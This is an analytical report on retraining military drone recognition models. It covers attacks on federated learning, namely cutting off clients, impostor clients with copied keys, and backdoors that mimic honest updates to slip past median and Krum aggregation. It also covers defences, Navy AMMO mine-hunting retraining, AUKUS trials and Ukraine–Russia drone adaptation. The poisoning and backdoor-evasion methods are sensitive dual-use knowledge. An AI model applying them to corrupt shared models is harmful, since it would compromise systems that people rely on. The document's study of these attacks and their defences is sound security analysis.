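A false-participant attack targets the list of units allowed to contribute updates. Joining the federation doesn't itself damage the model, but it lets the enemy send poisoned updates, which the server will treat like those from any trusted drone.

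Central training is also vulnerable to poisoning and backdoors, but an analyst can open a picture and see that its label is wrong. The main attraction of federated learning is that the pictures stay on board the drones, which removes this check on what each drone has contributed to the model. Even a central laboratory can't rely entirely on its pictures, because the enemy controls the appearance of much of the equipment that drones photograph.

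### Missing drones and an impostor

In *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*, Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an attacker cuts units off during training and then takes the place of one of them. They trained models to classify small pictures of everyday things on two sets of bench hardware, one with ten Raspberry Pi clients and one with seven faster Nvidia Jetson clients.

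In the first part, the attacker disconnected a growing share of the clients from the fifth of ten rounds onwards. The share rose from 20 to 80 per cent on the Raspberry Pi set, but stopped at 60 per cent on the Jetson set. The table shows accuracy after the tenth round.

| Clients and their data | No attack | Clients cut off | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi, similar data | 57.0% | 49.8% | 7.2 |
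| Raspberry Pi, uneven data | 55.4% | 39.6% | 15.8 |
| Jetson, similar data | 73.4% | 71.1% | 2.3 |
| Jetson, uneven data | 76.3% | 68.4% | 7.9 |

The remaining clients can largely make up for the missing ones if all the clients hold a similar mixture of pictures, but if each client has seen different things, a missing client's knowledge is lost. The faster clients lost less, perhaps because they had learned more before the attack began.

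The team also removed two clients that held about 31 per cent of the data between them and were the main source of pictures for two of the ten classes. Overall accuracy fell by 3.6 points, and the model needed seven rounds to reach 49 per cent, whereas the full group had reached 50 per cent in four. Accuracy on those two classes probably fell much further, but the reported figures cover all ten classes together. A fleet could be vulnerable in the same way. If only the drones in one sector have seen the new inflatable tank, an enemy who jams that sector during training stops the other drones from learning to recognise it, and the fleet's average score will hardly change.

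In the second part, five Raspberry Pi clients trained together while a sixth machine held a copy of one client's credentials. The server refused the impostor as long as the real client was connected. About a minute after the real client was forced off, the server accepted the impostor, and it merged the impostor's changes in the last two of the five rounds without recording a warning. Encryption did not prevent this, because the impostor had a valid key.

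Sabo and colleagues showed that an impostor could gain access, but they did not measure how much harm its poisoned changes would have done. They leave repeated trials with 50 to 100 clients to future work, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Their wireless network ran without a standard protection against forced disconnection. The attack followed a schedule fixed in advance, and the experiment included no defence for an adaptive attacker to learn and work around.

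Even so, the result matters to any force that loses drones over enemy territory, because a captured drone may still contain its keys. The force could cancel the keys of every drone that drops out, but jamming often disconnects drones that haven't been captured, and each would have to be readmitted by hand. Sabo and colleagues suggest requiring a returning unit to prove that it is the same physical device. That would stop an enemy from using copied keys on another device, but not from using the captured drone itself if it still works.

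### How the median resists a wild value

A server can limit a hostile participant's effect on the model with robust aggregation, which replaces the ordinary average with a rule that extreme values can't move far. Suppose five drones each propose a change to the same weight. Four honest drones send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a hostile one sends −20. The mean is −3.2, so one drone has turned an increase in the weight into a large decrease. The median, the middle value when the changes are sorted, is 1.0. If the hostile drone sent −2,000 instead, the mean would drop to about −399, but the median would still be 1.0.

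Other rules work similarly. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which here gives 0.97. Clipping limits the size of each change. With a limit of 2 in either direction, the hostile drone's −20 becomes −2 and the mean is 0.4, which is too small but has the right sign. Some methods treat all the weights together. Krum picks the complete set of changes that lies closest to its nearest neighbours, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the sets.

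These rules all rely on three assumptions, each of which can be false: honest changes resemble one another, hostile ones stand out, and most of the drones are honest.

### Attackers who stay close to the crowd

Suppose five honest drones send changes of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, with a median of 1.0. If two hostile drones join them and both send 0.6, the median falls to 0.8, although every value lies within the honest range. If the smaller change made the model worse at recognising tanks, the honest drones' training would tend to correct it in later rounds. But a backdoor affects only pictures that contain the trigger, and the honest drones have no such pictures, so their training would not tend to undo it.

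*TASER* (Huang and Yang, 2026) tested this kind of attack in a simulation with 200 clients, 40 of them hostile. Each of the 100 rounds used ten clients chosen at random. The models learned to recognise handwritten characters or everyday objects, not military targets. One attack used rare examples to hide its backdoor. The other made the hostile updates point in nearly the same direction as honest ones.

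Krum, one of its variants and the geometric median largely failed against both attacks. In some cases, the backdoor worked better with one of these rules than with no defence, because the rule classified hostile clients as honest. Defences that sort changes into groups and reject suspicious groups did better on average, but failed suddenly whenever they accepted a group with many hostile clients.

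Huang and Yang's own defence filters every client's changes without trying to identify hostile clients. It converts the changes into frequencies, much as image compression does with a picture, and keeps only the components that matter most to the ordinary task. They had noticed that attackers who imitate honest changes tend to concentrate the hidden part in a narrow band of frequencies, most of which the filter removes. Keeping the top 10 per cent of components held the attack success rate to about 15 per cent in one test and lowered ordinary accuracy by about 5 points. Keeping 30 per cent left more of the backdoor in place, while keeping only 5 per cent badly damaged the model.

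A success rate of 15 per cent still means that about one triggered picture in seven fools the model, and a drone takes many pictures on each flight. The attacks were also designed to get past older defences. Huang and Yang did not test an adaptive attacker who knew how their filter chose its components and hid the backdoor among those it keeps. Their result therefore shows only that the filter stops existing attacks, and a wartime enemy would be a harder test.

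### Too many hostile units, and honest ones that look hostile

The median also fails once hostile drones are in the majority. If three of the five drones send −20, the median is −20, whatever the other two send. Hostile drones can form a majority in a single round even when they are a small share of the whole fleet. In Huang and Yang's set-up, a fifth of the clients were hostile, so a round of ten clients included two hostile ones on average. The chance of six or more in a given round was only about 0.5 per cent, but the chance of this happening at least once in 100 rounds was 40 per cent. Sampling more clients in each round would make this much less likely, but would increase traffic.

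The most awkward limit for a fleet trying to learn about a new decoy is that taking the median can discard what honest drones with unusual data have learned. Suppose four drones have never seen the inflatable tank and send changes of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 for a weight that helps to recognise it. The fifth has seen the tank and sends 0.6. The mean is 0.14, so the shared model would learn a little from the fifth drone, but the median is 0, so it would learn nothing.

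Alruwaili and Tunc make the same point about intrusion detection. Some systems reduce the influence of clients whose data differ from the rest, or exclude clients that perform poorly. Alruwaili and Tunc warn that this can hide valid but unusual activity and delay the discovery of new attacks. Pooling is useful because it shares what drones learn from rare encounters, but a drone that has just had one looks much like one that an enemy has taken over.

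The rule for combining weights can't distinguish between the two using a single number, but a person with the pictures often can. A force could therefore ask for the pictures behind an unusual change, and leave the change out of the model until an analyst has checked them. Twenty pictures of 2 MB each take about nine minutes to send at 600 kbit/s, which is manageable for a few drones. However, an enemy with several captured units could send a stream of unusual changes to keep the analysts busy.

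### One server to guard, or many neighbours to judge

With a server, a force can put its guards, test pictures and best analysts in one place. The server receives every drone's changes, so it has the most to compare, and each drone sends it only one version. But an intruder who takes over the server can alter the model for every drone. Attackers sought this kind of access when they targeted servers that supplied firmware for Russian drones. If the server is jammed or destroyed, learning stops until the force replaces it.

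Drones that share updates directly with each other don't depend on a server, but each has to decide which neighbours to trust. Suppose 4 drones in a group of 13 are hostile, and each honest drone takes the median of its own update and those of four neighbours chosen at random. Each honest drone then has a 6.7 per cent chance of drawing at least three hostile neighbours, which is enough to control the median. An enemy who can choose where his drones fly can surround a single honest drone instead of relying on chance.

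A hostile peer can also send different changes to different neighbours, which computer scientists call equivocation. They call a member that may lie or misbehave in any way Byzantine. A drone that receives changes only from its neighbours has trouble detecting equivocation. Even without an enemy, drones that average only with their neighbours end up with different models, so one may classify an object as a tank when another does not.

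Li, Bhujel and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions*, propose a way for drones to agree on one model without a server. In each round, the drones start with the same weights and train on their own data. Each drone sends the resulting change in its weights to all the others, which forward what they received so that the drones can detect conflicting versions. The drones then vote on which changes to include. The honest drones all end up with the same list and apply the same calculation to it, so their models are identical.

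The method works as long as fewer than a third of the drones are hostile. With 13 drones it tolerates 4, and each decision needs the support of 9. Any two groups of 9 share at least 5 members, since 9 + 9 − 13 = 5. At most 4 of those can be hostile, so at least one is honest. An honest drone never supports two versions of the same change, so two versions cannot both be accepted. The final list has at least 9 changes, of which at least 5 come from honest drones. Every drone now judges changes from across the group, which removes the danger of a hostile neighbourhood.

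The drones also keep trust scores for one another. A drone loses influence if it sends conflicting messages to different drones, fails to respond, or sends updates that lie far from the others' or vary too much from round to round. These scores help against crude poisoning, but a drone that has just met a new decoy may also lose influence, because its update will suddenly differ from its neighbours' and from its own earlier ones.

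Li and colleagues tested the method on a computing cluster of 4 to 13 nodes that trained standard image classifiers. The method produced more accurate models than BALANCE, a leading defence for peer-to-peer learning, when some nodes sent conflicting messages to different peers and trained on swapped labels. Its lead grew as the nodes' data became less alike. The two performed about equally well against backdoors. Reaching agreement took little time compared with training. The design allows for attackers who change their behaviour over time, but the main results concern known kinds of attack, not an adaptive attacker who has studied the trust scores.

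Several of the method's assumptions would be hard to meet at the front. Every pair of drones has to be able to communicate, and every message has to arrive eventually. Drones that fall silent count towards the same limit as hostile ones. If 3 of the 13 are hostile and the enemy shoots down 2 more, only 8 honest drones remain, one short of the 9 that each decision needs. The 3 hostile drones can then halt the learning by refusing to vote. To restart it, a person or office has to remove the lost drones from the list of members, and so takes back part of the server's job.

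The number of messages also grows quickly with the size of the fleet. If each of 13 drones sends its change to all the others, and every drone then repeats and confirms each change to the whole group, a round takes about 4,200 messages before the voting starts. With 100 drones, it takes about 2 million. A large fleet would have to split into smaller groups, and an enemy would then need to capture only a third of one group to break the guarantee there.

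As a compromise, the drones can take turns as the server. No single drone is then worth attacking for long, but the one acting as server can still alter or delay the result.

Agreement among peers also guarantees only that the honest drones have the same model, which may still be a bad one. If a backdoor resembles the honest changes closely enough to get onto the list, every honest drone installs it in the same round. If peers install each new model as soon as they agree on it, nobody has time to test it first.

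## Military trials of rapid retraining

Armed forces have tested the whole retraining cycle on real vehicles, from recording data to installing the update, but they publish far less about the results than laboratories do. The fullest public record concerns naval mines. The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) speeds up retraining of the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines on the seabed.

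### Why a mine-hunting model fails in another sea

The drones search with side-scan sonar, which sends sound pulses to both sides and builds a picture from the echoes. A mine on flat sand appears as a bright spot with a dark shadow beside it. Trained operators traditionally looked for these shapes by eye, which took a lot of time and labour.

The sonar image depends on the seabed as well as on the mine. In *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing*, Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues (2024), most of whom work for SeeByte, an Edinburgh company that develops recognition models for AMMO, report that strong seabed textures can look like mines to the software or hide real ones. They also report that marine growth and currents change a mine's outline, and that differences in how sound travels through the water change its apparent size. The U.S. Navy acknowledges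 in a call for research proposals, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, that existing software was made for uniform seabeds with little marine life and can't tell targets from the clutter that marine life creates.

The problem extends beyond sonar. *SULAND v2* (2026), a paper on finding surface landmines with ordinary cameras, warns that detectors may do well on familiar scenes but fail on new soil, in new light or among different clutter. It adds that few researchers have tested for this.

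Training on every kind of seabed would help, but images of mines are scarce. *Mine-JEPA* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used a public collection of 1,170 sonar images, only 304 of which contain labelled objects. Of those objects, 437 are mine-like and 231 are not. In a test on just 86 small patches from the same collection, the best models found about 91 per cent of the mine-like objects. If a model did that well at sea and its misses were independent, it would find every mine in a field of 20 only about 15 per cent of the time. It would probably do worse on an unfamiliar seabed. Navies presumably have more images than they publish, but they too lack images of any mine they have never encountered.

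### From the seabed to the laboratory and back

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, began the project with the Navy in 2022. According to ExecutiveBiz, five companies built the tools for tracking, changing and redeploying the models: Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory develop the models.

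Some of the old delay came from installing models after they had been trained. Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) explains that the Navy used to tie updates of the recognition software to hardware maintenance, so a finished model could go unused until the vehicle was serviced. AMMO separated software updates from maintenance. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Navy was sending new models to the drones remotely when they surfaced, instead of taking the drones out of the water.

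A drone searches on its own while submerged, and sailors review the images it collects. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* describes monitoring software that helps developers find the important images by placing similar ones close together on a map. If new images fall far from those the model trained on, the seabed or the objects on it have probably changed, and the developers can look at what the model got wrong. This can expose a mistake even when the model was confident, though it would be much less useful against a decoy that returns the same echo as a real mine. The developers then retrain the model, and Latent AI's software fits it to the drone's small computer, where the company says the model runs four times faster.

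SeeByte has also found a way for a drone to work out, without contacting anyone, where it would be likely to miss a mine. The software inserts computer-generated objects at random positions in a fresh sonar image, runs the recognition model, and records which objects the model finds. After many repetitions, the drone has a map of the difficult places. In a simulated mission, it returned to them at the end to collect more data. The model doesn't change, so this needs no release decision. Guerneve and colleagues found that the same patch of seabed can be easy from one direction and hard from another, so a full map takes two passes at right angles. The map covers only the object shapes that engineers have put into the software, so the drone could still miss a new type of mine in an area mapped as easy.

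The Navy ran the full retraining cycle at an exercise in autumn 2023. Commander Eli Ford, of the office responsible for underwater bomb disposal, said the teams collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and sent the models back to the operators. Each drone controls itself underwater, while its models are trained and released ashore.

### Days, six days or two weeks

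Published update times differ, sometimes between documents from the same company. Verdict (2024) reports the DIU's figure of a few days. Domino Data Lab (2024) gave two weeks in a press release dated the same day as the DIU's announcement. The company's later case study, *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, uses nearly the same sentence but gives six days.

| Who reports it | Time to send out a model | Time to retrain a model |
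|---|---|---|
| DIU, in Verdict and ExecutiveBiz | Six months to a few days, a cut of 97% | Not given separately |
| A DIU project leader, in Bloomberg | Six months to less than a week | Not given |
| Domino Data Lab, June 2024 | Six months to two weeks | 12 months to two weeks |
| Domino Data Lab, later case study, and August 2026 | Six months to six days | 12 months to six days |
| Latent AI | Six months to a few days, given both as 97% and as "18x" | Not given separately |

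Most of these figures agree, allowing for rounding. A 97 per cent cut from six months leaves five or six days, which fits "a few days", "less than a week" and "six days". A cut to two weeks would be 92 per cent. Latent AI's eighteenfold reduction would leave about ten days, which contradicts its own figure of 97 per cent, about a 33-fold reduction.

Neither the DIU nor Domino explains why the figures differ. The work may have become faster after June 2024, but ExecutiveBiz dates the 97 per cent cut to the exercise in autumn 2023, months before Domino published its two-week figure. Perhaps the exercise produced the best time and two weeks was what the teams could manage routinely. It is also unclear whether retraining a model and sending it out take six days each, one after the other, or six days in total, because Domino's 2026 article lists them separately and then refers to a single six-day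 cycle.

All these figures measure the time to update, not accuracy. They also leave out how long it takes to notice an unfamiliar mine and what share of the drones received the new model. The whole process of adapting therefore takes longer than six days, by an unknown amount.

The public evidence on performance is thin. Commodore Shaun Lieb, who commanded the task force involved, said his people updated the models while "remaining confident in their performance". DIU officials told Bloomberg that the recognition software had halved the time needed to search the seabed, and that missions needed ten fewer sailors and took two days less. Those benefits come from using recognition software at all, not from retraining it quickly, and the figures do not measure how many mines the software missed.

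There appears to be no public evaluation of AMMO by anyone outside the programme. The GAO, which audits US government spending for Congress, has reviewed the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) as a whole. It noted the DIU's own report that 51 per cent of its completed prototypes went into production, so AMMO's move to production shows that the Navy wanted it but is not unusual. In a separate competition for finding mines on the seabed, the DIU set accuracy targets, preferring systems that classify at least 60 per cent of mines correctly with no more than 40 per cent false alarms. If the Navy published the same two measures for an AMMO model before and after retraining, outsiders could judge whether six days of retraining had improved the model.

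### Money for AMMO and mines in the Strait of Hormuz

Spending on AMMO has grown much faster than the public evidence. Bloomberg reported that the DIU's original contracts with the companies were worth up to $7.5 million. In April 2025 the Pentagon gave Domino a further $16.5 million through a programme for buying new technology quickly, as the company announced in *Domino Secures APFIT Award for Advanced AI* (2025). Axios reported in *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* that the work would extend beyond mines.

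A year later the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million. A Reuters report of 1 May, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (Stone, 2026), linked the contract to the Strait of Hormuz, where President Trump had said the Navy was clearing Iranian mines after weeks of war. Clearing them could take months. Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, said that if drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic had to move to the strait, the Navy could have them ready in a week instead of a year.

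Robinson was describing a hypothetical case. A Navy spokesman had no immediate comment, and Domino's article of August 2026 mentions the contract but reports no result from the strait. Robinson's example combines two changes, a new seabed and a new mine. Drones can survey a new seabed in a few days, but the Navy needs images of Iranian mines before it can train on them. If it has already recovered some mines, or has drawings good enough to generate realistic sonar images, retraining within a week may be plausible. Otherwise, finding examples will take most of the time, as it did for the fleet that needed 50 recordings of the inflatable tank.

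### Aegis ships and a radar's weights

Lockheed Martin makes a similar claim about Aegis, the combat system US Navy ships use to track aircraft and missiles and direct weapons against them. According to the company's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026), the ships' mission data goes to its AI centre, where specialists use it to update files of weights that help the radar separate real threats from other tracks. The company says that preparing the weights used to take weeks by hand and now takes hours, and that the whole process used to take months and now takes "days or even hours".

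This is the maker's own claim, with no figures for accuracy, false alarms or the number of ships updated. The saving comes from replacing only the weights, with automated tests, and leaving the certified software alone. This division is sensible, but new weights can change which tracks the crew sees as threats, so certifying the surrounding code doesn't show that the update is safe.

The company also writes that Aegis learns continuously from every mission, although the process it describes takes place ashore. The company is developing a kit of processors that would move that process on board. A ship could then adapt without a link to land, but the models on different ships would start to differ.

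### Retraining in flight at Upavon

The best-known trial of faster retraining took place on 28 April 2023 at Upavon in southern England. It was part of AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and involved more than 70 people. The War Zone's *Drone Swarms Got Targeting System Updates In Flight In Recent AUKUS Demo* describes British Blue Bear Ghost drones and Australian CT220 drones flying as networked swarms. British tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and robot vehicles took part on the ground. Contractors also supplied old self-propelled guns and a Czechoslovak-built relative of the Soviet BMP-1, so the software had more than current British equipment to recognise.

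The Australian defence department claimed several world firsts, among them "live retraining at the edge of models in flight" and the exchange of models between the countries' aircraft. "At the edge" means on or near the drones instead of in a distant data centre, so the drones may have retrained the models on board or received new weights from a computer on the ground. The War Zone suggests that engineers reprogrammed the software and uploaded it during the mission, and mentions that the US Air Force had already updated recognition software on a U-2 spy plane in flight. If jamming cuts the link to the ground, a drone can keep learning only if it trains on board.

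The three governments disclosed little else. The War Zone found few details of the trial's scenarios, and it did not report the models' accuracy before or after retraining, the transfer times, the quality of the links or whether they were jammed. It also did not report who labelled the new pictures or who approved the new model. The trial showed that models could be transferred between two countries' aircraft and changed during a flight, but it is not known whether the drones recognised more vehicles afterwards.

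### Three countries, three servers

By 2026 the three armies were working on the shared data behind the models. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes the Army Warfighting Experiment 2026 (AWE26), which lasted three weeks near Copehill Down. After two weeks of preparation, the three countries took turns flying missions. Information collected by a British swarm went to a British server, which passed it straight to the American and Australian servers. Each country therefore had its own central node for shared information, and the three nodes exchanged data as equals.

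The partners also shared pictures for training recognition software. Soldiers entered many of these, which a drone pilot in the Irish Guards called "a mammoth task". The experiment also involved getting the three countries to agree on what a swarm may do. The British Army calls the data sharing a breakthrough, but it does not report accuracy, transfer times or results under jamming, or set out the agreed rules. It also does not mention retraining in flight, so AWE26 cannot show whether this has improved since the 2023 Upavon trial.

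Sharing is attractive because each ally may hold too few pictures to retrain a model alone. Suppose retraining takes 50 pictures of a new decoy, and Britain has 20, the United States 20 and Australia 10. If they pool their pictures, they can retrain at once. But if the American pictures come from a secret sensor and stay in the United States, Britain and Australia have only 30 between them.

Pictures of the newest enemy equipment are often the most secret, since they can reveal where a sensor was and how well it sees. AMMO faced a version of this problem within one country, as Domino's platform began in a computing environment approved for sensitive but unclassified data, and in 2025 the company was still preparing to work at the secret level. A country can share the trained weights with an ally and keep the pictures, but the weights may reveal some information about the pictures, and the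 ally can't check the labels.

An ally's images can teach a model general features even if they come from a different sensor. *BenthicDINO* (2026) describes a sonar model trained on natural seabed off the Catalan coast, with no wrecks, and then applied to shipwrecks recorded with a different sonar. After the researchers trained a new final stage on labelled wrecks, it outlined them better than models trained only on the wreck images. Kwon and colleagues likewise improved their mine classifier by mixing synthetic greyscale images with real ones in false colour. Each country still needs labelled examples from its own equipment. Even the best model in the shipwreck comparison, which was first trained on ordinary photographs, reached an average overlap of only 0.445 with the real wrecks, where 1 is perfect.

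Differing rules on the use of force are harder to deal with, because they affect the labels and the settings. One country might let a drone attack an air-defence radar without further approval but require an operator's consent for any other vehicle. If its ally has labelled radar trucks as "military vehicle", someone has to relabel the pictures. An update can also change the effect of a rule that has itself stayed the same. Suppose British drones report only objects that the model scores above 0.9, and new weights from an ally raise the typical score of a civilian lorry from 0.85 to 0.92. The drones would start reporting lorries to British operators as possible targets, while a country with a threshold of 0.7 would have seen them all along and might notice no difference. So each country has to test a shared model against its own rules, which uses up some of the time that sharing saved.

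### What an exercise leaves out

Exercises can reveal faults in the chain that no simulation includes, such as a file in the wrong format, a missing permission or the unit at Red Flag that never learned its update had arrived. But if a force tries the full cycle once and it works, the true success rate could still be as low as 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ten successes in ten attempts would raise that lower limit to 74 per cent, and raising it to 95 per cent would take 59 successes in a row.

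A realistic enemy is the hardest part of a trial to stage. The public accounts of AMMO, Upavon and AWE26 describe no opponent who changed a decoy after seeing the update, slipped false pictures into the training data or captured a drone with its cryptographic keys. A more demanding trial would let an opposing team do these things and choose when to jam. The organisers would count wrong identifications from the first encounter until the whole fleet had the update, and would run the same missions with a second fleet that received no updates.

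The British Army plans a larger experiment for 2027 that mixes real and virtual drones to reach the numbers expected in combat. Virtual drones can put a realistic load on the servers and links, and losing them costs nothing. But their imagery contains only what programmers have drawn, so the army will still need real drones to test whether a retrained model recognises a new target.

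## How Ukraine and Russia spread lessons in war

In Ukraine, unlike in the military trials, each side faces an enemy that changes its decoys, jammers and tactics in response. On both sides, people still pass on most of the lessons. An experienced pilot teaches newcomers how to ambush a supply truck, a technician moves a radio link to a frequency that the enemy isn't jamming, and a factory redesigns a part after a complaint from the front. Units also install new firmware, the built-in software that runs a drone's controls and radio, such as the Russian "1001" package, whose servers came under attack. None of this shared learning requires retraining a recognition model. Retrained models account for a smaller share of the lessons, and there is much less evidence of what they have achieved.

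### Many workshops, and a state that copies and scales

According to *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026), Ukraine relies on hundreds of firms and volunteer groups that work closely with front-line units, and some combat units do their own research and development. In Russia, the state takes the lead in choosing, producing and scaling up new weapons. Zagorodnyuk, though a former Ukrainian defence minister, writes that each side is ahead in some areas. Kirichenko (2025), in *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war*, adds that Russia studied Ukrainian tactics and technology, then concentrated on mass-producing a limited range of models.

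Ukraine and Russia differ mainly in learning and release, not in how they control drones in flight. On both sides, a person still makes most strike decisions. According to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays a New York Times report, most drones that use artificial intelligence still need someone to confirm the target, although both armies have used small numbers of fully autonomous attack drones.

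If a Ukrainian crew's drones keep losing their video link, the crew can call the maker and may have a fix within days. A neighbouring brigade that buys from another maker may never hear of the fix. A Russian crew may wait longer, but once the state adopts a fix, its factories can build it into every new drone of that type.

Russia is less centralised than this suggests. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the history of the Molniya, a cheap attack drone made of foam and plywood. Civilian engineers and volunteers designed it in garages, outside the state's design bureaus. The first reports of its use in combat appeared in May 2024. The state then paid for mass production and put the company Sudoplatov in charge. The first version flew 30 to 40 kilometres, and a later one with two engines reached 80.

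By contrast, Kronshtadt, a Russian company that depended on government contracts, presented plans for drone swarms from 2021 onwards, but CSIS found no evidence that any had entered service. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov has said he is satisfied with "garage-level development and assembly". In cases such as the Molniya, Russia leaves invention to many small groups but decides centrally what to mass-produce.

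Private drone schools also do some of the teaching. According to CSIS, they revise their courses continually, let trainees test new equipment and pass the trainees' comments to the engineers. CSIS considers these schools one of the main reasons new drones spread quickly through the Russian army.

### How Rubicon combines fighting, testing and teaching

Russia's best-known attempt to spread lessons faster is the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies, which Belousov set up on 2 August 2024. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), earlier Russian drone projects had useful experience, but they depended on money from volunteers and their methods spread unevenly through the army. At Rubicon, Belousov put research, analysis, procurement, training and combat under one commander.

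Rubicon's researchers include groups for computer vision, artificial intelligence, electronic warfare and reverse engineering. Its test detachments try out attack drones, ground robots and robot boats, and its analysts study how units use them. Its combat detachments then experiment with new equipment and tactics against the Ukrainian army. Unlike ordinary Russian units, they get their equipment directly from the manufacturers and send feedback straight to them, which helps the manufacturers improve their drones faster.

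Other units learn from Rubicon mainly through training and doctrine, the army's official guidance on how to fight. Its detachments teach the latest methods to drone and anti-drone crews from ordinary units in the occupied areas. People are doing the learning here, even if some of Rubicon's staff work on models.

Its direct reach is limited, however. In 2025 the training department had six platoons of 18 people. If all 108 taught five trainees at a time in two-week courses, they would train about 14,000 people a year. Russia's drone branch had about 87,000 people at the end of 2025 and planned to have 165,000 a year later. The detachments also do some teaching, but a new method can reach the whole force quickly only if trainees teach others.

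Rubicon's detachments attack drone crews and supply vehicles well behind the front. Parts of three detachments fought in Russia's Kursk region, where the Foreign Policy Research Institute credits them with a key role in driving out Ukrainian troops. In April 2025 they moved to the Donetsk region, where they had an immediate effect. Some Ukrainian brigades near Kostiantynivka attributed Russian advances to Rubicon because the brigades could no longer supply their infantry and drone positions. By June 2026, Rubicon had still not enabled a Russian breakthrough.

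### Fibre-optic drones, ground robots and the Geran

A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable back to its operator, so jamming can't cut the link. The spread of these drones and Ukraine's response to them are the most clearly dated example of both sides adapting.

In 2022, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade tried to deliver explosives with remote-controlled toy cars, but gave up because flying drones worked better. *The Evolution of Ground Drones* (Hill, 2026) reports that the brigade returned to ground robots in the spring of 2024, when Russian fibre-optic drones were hitting more and more supply vehicles. It formed a ground-robot unit, which was delivering supplies by summer and evacuated its first casualty in the autumn. The early robots were crude machines that volunteers built in garages. Jamming or terrain could block their radio links, and they had no cameras, so the brigade needed a flying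 drone to see the road.

One brigade had therefore found a response within months, but the rest of the army took longer. By April 2026, nearly two years after Khartiia's first supply runs, ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, or about 240 a day, according to RBC-Ukraine's *NATO impressed by Ukrainian combat robots, praise their key battlefield edge* (2026).

Meanwhile, Russia was spreading its own method. Kirichenko dates the first large-scale use of fibre-optic drones to the fighting in Kursk in late 2024. By December 2025, Russia was using the same tactics throughout southern and eastern Ukraine.

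| First step | What followed | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Russian fibre-optic drones hit supply vehicles, spring 2024 | One Ukrainian brigade delivers supplies by robot, summer 2024 | About three months |
| The same brigade's first supply runs, summer 2024 | More than 22,000 robot missions in three months across Ukraine's forces, by April 2026 | Just under two years |
| Russia uses fibre-optic drones in large numbers in Kursk, late 2024 | The same tactics across southern and eastern Ukraine, by December 2025 | About a year |
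| Belousov founds Rubicon, August 2024 | Its detachments finish in Kursk and move to Donetsk, April 2025 | Eight months |
| Russia begins regular attacks with Geran drones, late 2022 | Ukraine reports interceptor drones that destroy them autonomously, by June 2026 | Up to three and a half years |

The dates fit the usual description, in which Ukraine finds solutions quickly and Russia spreads solutions widely, but they don't prove it because the intervals start and end with different kinds of events. A brigade can start using ground robots with a few donated machines, while a whole army has to buy thousands and train people to drive them. The end dates are also only when somebody reported the result, so the actual spread may have been faster.

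The Geran is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, a long-range drone that explodes when it hits its target. Zagorodnyuk reports that Russia has launched hundreds at a time since late 2022, and recently almost a thousand in a night. Over the same period, Russia improved the drones' payload, navigation and targeting. It also began steering some of its long-range drones by live video over Starlink, the American satellite network, but Ukraine got that use restricted in February 2026.

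Ukraine has turned to interceptor drones because shooting down cheap drones with expensive missiles soon uses up its missile stocks. At first people flew the interceptors, and tactics and piloting skill mattered most. By June 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, new interceptors were destroying Shahed-type drones by themselves, and one developer had automated 95 per cent of the process. These are official claims, and the ministry gives no success rate. If they are right, interception now depends partly on models instead of pilots. Developers may then need new footage when a Geran has a new engine or a different shape, whereas a pilot might adjust after seeing one.

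### What variety and scale have cost

Ukraine's variety of drone makers has produced several early leads, including the attack boats that broke Russia's blockade of the Black Sea. It has not prevented large output, which Zagorodnyuk puts at a reported 4 million drones for 2025. He also credits drone units, which make up a fifth of Ukraine's personnel, with more than 80 per cent of enemy casualties. The casualty figure reflects how much Ukraine depends on drones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having many makers.

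Variety also multiplies the work of spreading a fix. If 20 makers each write their own control software and a new jammer defeats all of it, 20 teams have to solve the problem, and the brigades that buy from the slowest team will get a fix last. Haladei (2025), in *Ukrainian company develops universal operating system for ground drones*, describes the Droid Box, a control system that the Ukrainian firm DevDroid offered in October 2025 for other manufacturers to build into their ground robots. If most manufacturers did so, a single fix would work for all their robots, but they would also share any flaw in the system.

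Russia's concentration on a few models makes training, repair and mass production easier, but it also slows invention, although fibre-optic drones are an important exception. Kirichenko judges that Moscow has achieved no major technological breakthrough and has gained ground through scale, training and constant experiment. The Foreign Policy Research Institute finds that Russia's ordinary forces generally adapt slowly, and that Rubicon partly makes up for this.

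Rubicon grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later, and its standard detachment grew from 149 posts to 474. To fill the new posts, Rubicon lowered its entry standards and took drone crews from ordinary regiments and brigades, which probably left those units with less reconnaissance and fire support. Ukraine weakened its own brigades in the same way when it enlarged the elite drone units of its Drone Line programme.

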